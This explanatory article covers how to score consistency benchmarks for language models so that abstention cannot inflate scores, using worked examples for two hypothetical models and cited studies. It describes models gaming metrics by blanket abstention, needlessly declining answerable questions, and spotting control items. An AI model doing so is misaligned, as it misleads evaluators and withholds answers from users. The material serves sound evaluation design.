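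Whether 60% is good enough depends on the cost of an error. Under a rule named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above

penalty ÷ (1 + penalty)

where a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, so the model should decline the *Homeland* question. With a penalty of half a point, the threshold is 33%, and it should answer if Showtime is correct. The same abstention could be sensible in a medical service and unhelpful in a quiz.

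Kour and colleagues similarly argue that in most applications, a model asked for its opinion on a controversial question should ideally give a neutral answer or refuse to answer. On that view, a high consistency score from a model that stays neutral on abortion reflects good behaviour, but it does not measure how stable the model's opinions would be if it expressed them.

The alternative to abstaining may also be worse. A model could remove the clash by always giving its most common answer, as models do when developers reward them for matching the majority. It would then be fully consistent, but if that answer were HBO, every user would get the wrong network with no sign of doubt.

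This defence covers only questions on which the model's answers are unreliable, so it does not apply to the model that Che and colleagues trained, which declined questions it could answer correctly at least 94% of the time. Abstaining on unstable questions also does not protect users from errors that the model repeats under every wording.

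## Which scoring rules resist gaming by abstention?

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each question comes in two equivalent wordings and counts as answered only if the model answers both. Model X answers 90 questions and is consistent on 72 of them. Model Y answers 40 and is consistent on 38.

| Score | Model X | Model Y |
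|---|---|---|
| Consistent items ÷ items answered | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Consistent items ÷ all items | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Neither score shows which model is more coherent. Y may have answered only the questions that were easy for it, and X leads over all items because it answered more than twice as many. If Y had answered the other 60 items, its score over all 100 could have been anywhere from 0.38 (consistent on none of them) to 0.98 (consistent on all of them). X's score could only have been between 0.72 and 0.82.

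### Separate counts

The cheapest remedy is to publish the counts behind the scores.

| Result for the two wordings | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 72 | 38 |
| Contradiction | 18 | 2 |
| Switch | 6 | 14 |
| Abstains on both | 4 | 46 |

A model can still avoid contradictions by abstaining, but its abstentions are visible because every item it declines appears in one of the last two rows. Ravikumar similarly proposes that accuracy benchmarks score correct, wrong and abstained as separate outcomes and publish the abstention rate with them.

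The weakness of reporting four counts is that they don't rank the models. Suppose a contradiction is as bad as *w* unanswered items. X's total penalty is then 18*w* + 10 and Y's is 2*w* + 60, which are equal when *w* is 3.125. Y is the better choice for anyone who thinks a contradiction is worse than about three unanswered items, but this doesn't show which model has steadier beliefs.

### Comparing at equal coverage

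A fairer comparison would make X as selective as Y. The evaluator ranks X's 90 answered items by confidence, keeps the top 40, and calculates consistency on those. Repeating this for other cut-offs gives a curve of consistency against coverage. For X it might look like this:

| Items kept | Consistent | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 61 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 37 | 0.93 |

At 40 items, X is consistent on 37 and Y on 38. Y's 15-point lead has nearly disappeared, which suggests that it came from answering fewer questions.

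The curve needs a confidence signal, which the evaluator should not calculate from the replies being scored. Ranking items by whether the two wordings agreed would put all 72 consistent items first and make X look perfect. It is safer to sample a single wording repeatedly or to ask the model separately how confident it is, but these signals vary in quality. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the confidence some large models state does not reflect their actual performance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities of the model's answers did, though each predicted abstention independently of the other. If X has a poor signal, its curve will stay near 0.80 at every coverage, and the evaluator will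 underrate it.

Moon's study of open models shows that such comparisons can be fragile. Moon compared the questions each model declined with the same number it would have declined based only on its own estimate that its answer was correct. On average, the models' actual choices gave up about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions. When Moon instead used the model's estimate, made before answering, of whether it knew the answer, the actual choices gave up about 6 fewer per 100, though that difference could be due to chance. The results also changed with the grader and with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts.

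The curve also can't show what Y would do beyond 40 items. For that, the evaluator needs answers to the questions Y declined.

### A second pass without abstention

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtains such answers by asking again. It introduces the Refusal Index, which measures how well a model chooses the questions it declines. "Refusal" here means declining for lack of knowledge, not for reasons of policy.

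1. The model takes a factual test in which it may decline to answer.
2. It gets the declined questions again, with an instruction always to give an answer. If it still declines, the answer counts as wrong.
3. Each question now falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model first declined it and whether its eventual answer was right.
4. The researchers assume that each question has a hidden tendency to be declined and a hidden tendency to be answered wrongly, which together follow a normal distribution. They find the correlation ρ between the two that makes the four counts most likely.
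5. They convert this to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6 ÷ π) × arcsin(ρ ÷ 2)

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions on the first pass and gets 50 wrong across both passes. If 25 of the wrong answers are to questions it first declined, its abstentions are unrelated to its errors and the index is 0. The index is 0.57 if 35 of them are, and 1 if all 50 are. Declining more questions doesn't raise the index unless the model declines the ones it would get wrong.

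Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets, and used four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees to see which measures stayed steady. For five models, the index varied across the prompts by an average of 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 22% for a common score that combines accuracy and coverage. It also agreed well with a method that takes far more computation because it asks each question 100 times. The index ranked models less consistently across test settings than plain accuracy did, scoring 0.47 against 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between rankings. Its advantage appeared only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate.

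An evaluator without an answer key can adapt the design by replacing "wrong" with "contradictory". A high index then means the model abstains mainly where its answers would have contradicted each other.

Suppose that on a second pass Y gives matching answers on 48 of the 60 items it had left unanswered, and X does so on 4 of its 10. Y is then consistent on 86 of all 100 items and X on 76, so Y leads again.

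But forced answers may not express beliefs. If Y guessed at random, about 30 of the 60 pairs would match, and if it always said "yes" when forced, all 60 would. The instruction to answer can also change replies by itself. Pan and colleagues used it only for declined questions, so their final set of answers comes from two prompts. It is cleaner to ask every question without an abstention option and then ask them all again with one, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does. Pan and colleagues add that their method suits only models that follow such instructions, needs large datasets, and may not work for safety refusals.

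### Correcting for chance

Kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, can show whether answers match because a model tends to give the same answer whatever the question. Suppose X and Y answered as follows, with the mixed pairs split evenly between yes-then-no and no-then-yes.

| Model and items | Yes to both | No to both | Mixed | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
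| X, 90 answered | 36 | 36 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Y, 40 answered | 37 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| X, all 100 after the second pass | 38 | 38 | 24 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Y, all 100 after the second pass | 85 | 1 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Y's lead disappears because its agreement on all 100 items is hardly better than chance. It answers "yes" so often that its answers would nearly always match even if it ignored the questions. Half of the questions have the answer "no", so the correct answers can't explain why it says "yes" so often.

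The same correction removes the reward for blanket abstention if abstention counts as one more answer. Suppose a model abstains on both wordings of 98 items and on only one wording of the other two, a different wording each time. Its agreement is 0.98, but its kappa is about −0.01. If a model always abstains, its observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which the evaluator should report as "undefined" and not replace with a number. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of training against false answers, leaves out questions where every sampled reply is "I don't know", because accuracy among the answers is similarly undefined. In a consistency test, leaving out such questions without reporting how many there were would reward abstention again.

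Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of questions. If 95% of the correct answers were "yes", a knowledgeable model would say "yes" about as often as Y does and would lose credit for it. Balancing the questions avoids this. For open questions, such as which network first aired *Homeland*, two unrelated answers rarely match by chance, so correcting for chance changes the score little unless the model keeps giving the same reply, such as "don't know".

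### Peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists faced this problem earlier, when they wanted to pay people for honest reports that nobody could check. Their solution, peer prediction, pays each person based on how their report relates to someone else's. Paying for agreement alone fails because people can all give the same report without looking at the task. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls such uninformative outcomes a long-standing concern. Even in the original scheme, honesty was a stable strategy but some other stable strategies paid more, as *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) points out.

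*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) rewards a worker for agreeing with another worker on a task and subtracts an estimate of how often the two would agree if they answered blindly. Applied to two wordings, this is close to the numerator of kappa, observed agreement minus expected agreement. On the items they answered, X would get 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and Y would get 0.95 − 0.905 = 0.045. A model that always abstains would get 1 − 1 = 0. Shnayder and colleagues extend the idea to reports with more than two possible values. In their scheme, no stable combination of strategies earns more than honesty, and uninformed ones earn strictly less.

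Qiu, Carroll and Allen have applied peer prediction to language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a separate "expert" model predicts one model's answer, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The second model earns

ln P(target's answer given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

Here the source is the model being scored, and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. Suppose the expert gives the target a 25% chance of answering "Showtime" and raises this to 75% after reading the source's answer. The source scores ln 3, or about 1.10. If the source answers "I don't know" and the expert's estimate stays at 25%, the source scores 0.

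Rewards from a very weak expert, with only 0.135 billion parameters, restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training. The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the result for large, varied groups of models.

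A consistency test satisfies these conditions poorly, because the two "peers" are the same model. If the model wrongly believes that HBO first aired *Homeland*, one wrong answer predicts the other perfectly. A model that said "yes" to every question about television and "no" to everything else could also do well on Dasgupta and Ghosh's measure, because its answers would match across wordings and vary across questions, even though they would contain no knowledge. Different models are better peers, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

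### Control items

Peer prediction may also be unnecessary if the evaluator can check a few answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studied settings such as students grading one another's work. It compared a large set of peer-prediction schemes with a simpler rule, in which the evaluator checks a report against a trusted grade with some probability and otherwise gives a fixed reward. The simpler rule gave stronger incentives for honesty and needed fewer trusted grades.

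The equivalent in a consistency test is to mix in questions that the model is known to be able to answer. The evaluator might choose questions that the model got right in ten out of ten earlier runs without an abstention option. If the model declines them during the test, it is abstaining unnecessarily. Suppose Y gets 20 such questions and answers nine of the ten whose correct answer is "yes", but only two of the ten whose correct answer is "no". Y mostly declines when the correct answer is "no", even though it can answer those questions too. This fits the habit that kappa revealed.

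Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of how often a model abstains needlessly. Even if it declines none of them, its true rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

The larger problem is that a model may distinguish the controls from the other items. If the controls are famous, short or easy, a model that answers familiar questions and declines everything else will pass them all. The controls should match the other items in topic, length and difficulty, and the evaluator should replace them regularly. The match can't be perfect, though, because questions that a model always gets right will tend to be easier than the rest.

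### A penalty for wrong answers

When an answer key exists for the whole test, the evaluator can penalize errors, but most benchmarks don't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

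Chow's rule turns a penalty into a confidence threshold. An evaluator can also work in reverse and find the penalty *L* that produces a chosen threshold *t*. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, a model that answers with a probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

If the evaluator sets *L* to *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), this is positive when

*p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*)

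The term *pt* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *p* > *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only above confidence *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (An early version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adapt to it. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. For Gemini, the safeguard reduced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, which would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped the other three models.

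A consistency score that ignored abstentions would also reward this safeguard, but it would credit the model for withholding contradictory answers even if most of them were right. A penalty on wrong answers gives credit only when declining was better than answering.

When there is no answer key, the obvious substitute for correctness is agreement between answers, with 1 point for a matching pair, 0 for a pair that includes an abstention and −*L* for a contradiction.

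| Penalty | Threshold | Model X | Model Y | Abstain on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72 | 38 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 18 | 32 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −90 | 20 | 0 |

Blanket abstention no longer gets a perfect score. However, the ranking changes when the penalty crosses 2.125, so the evaluator has to set the penalty before seeing the results.

Agreement is also a poor substitute for correctness. The threshold applies to the chance that two answers match, so a model that always says HBO would earn full marks. A model that chooses randomly between Showtime and HBO needs to favour one of them at least 85% of the time before its answers match in 75% of pairs. The rule therefore encourages models to settle on one answer, right or wrong. If the evaluator had correct answers for even part of the test, such as the control items, they could penalise models for settling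 on a wrong one.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Announcing a penalty is useful only if models act on it. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li found that models barely responded to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions with penalties of 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The two studies used different questions and instructions, which may explain the different results.

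The researchers then built the penalty into training, an approach they call reinforced hesitation. They trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles, using a different penalty for each copy. With a penalty of 1 point, the model learned to decline about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20 points, it abstained on everything. No copy was best under every scoring rule. The one trained without a penalty scored highest when errors weren't penalized (0.84) but got −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points per error. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

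Moon's study, which found that open models' abstention hardly changes with the stated threshold, also tested whether this happens because the models misjudge their own chances of being right. Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 main models averaged 0.04. Telling them the probability barely helped, so misjudgment can't be the whole explanation. All of the models in the study had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may do better.

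An evaluator can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by collecting an answer to every question and counting only those above a set confidence. Moon tried this with confidence estimates adjusted on questions with known answers. Across the 12 models, the share of answers counted fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, as it should. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of quiz questions and tested them on another, the results at 75% were sometimes worse than abstaining on every question.

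Evaluators can also leave the penalty unannounced. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducted 4 points per error from commercial question-answering systems without telling them, to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold either. An unannounced penalty therefore measures a model's usual caution, while an announced one measures whether the model can adjust it. A consistency report should state whether the penalty was announced.

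### A reporting template

A minimal report for model Y would look like this.

| Entry | Model Y |
|---|---|
| Test | 100 yes-or-no questions, two wordings each, half with the answer "yes" |
| Abstention instruction | Exact text, identical for both wordings; no penalty stated |
| Coverage (both wordings answered) | 40% |
| Same answer | 38 |
| Contradictions | 2 |
| Switches | 14 |
| Abstains on both wordings | 46 |
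| Consistency on answered items | 0.95, or 0.47 after correction for chance |
| Clashes when one wording is repeated | 1 of the 40 answered items |
| Consistency at equal coverage (40 items) | 0.95, against 0.93 for model X |
| Second pass without abstention | Same answer on 86 of 100 items, or 0.05 after correction for chance |
| Control items answered | 9 of 10 with the answer "yes", 2 of 10 with the answer "no" |

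The first eight entries and the chance correction need no extra queries to the model, while repeating a wording, the second pass and the control items require them. An evaluator who can't run the second pass should fill in that row with the range of possible results, from 38 to 98 items, so that readers can see how much Y's abstentions leave unknown.
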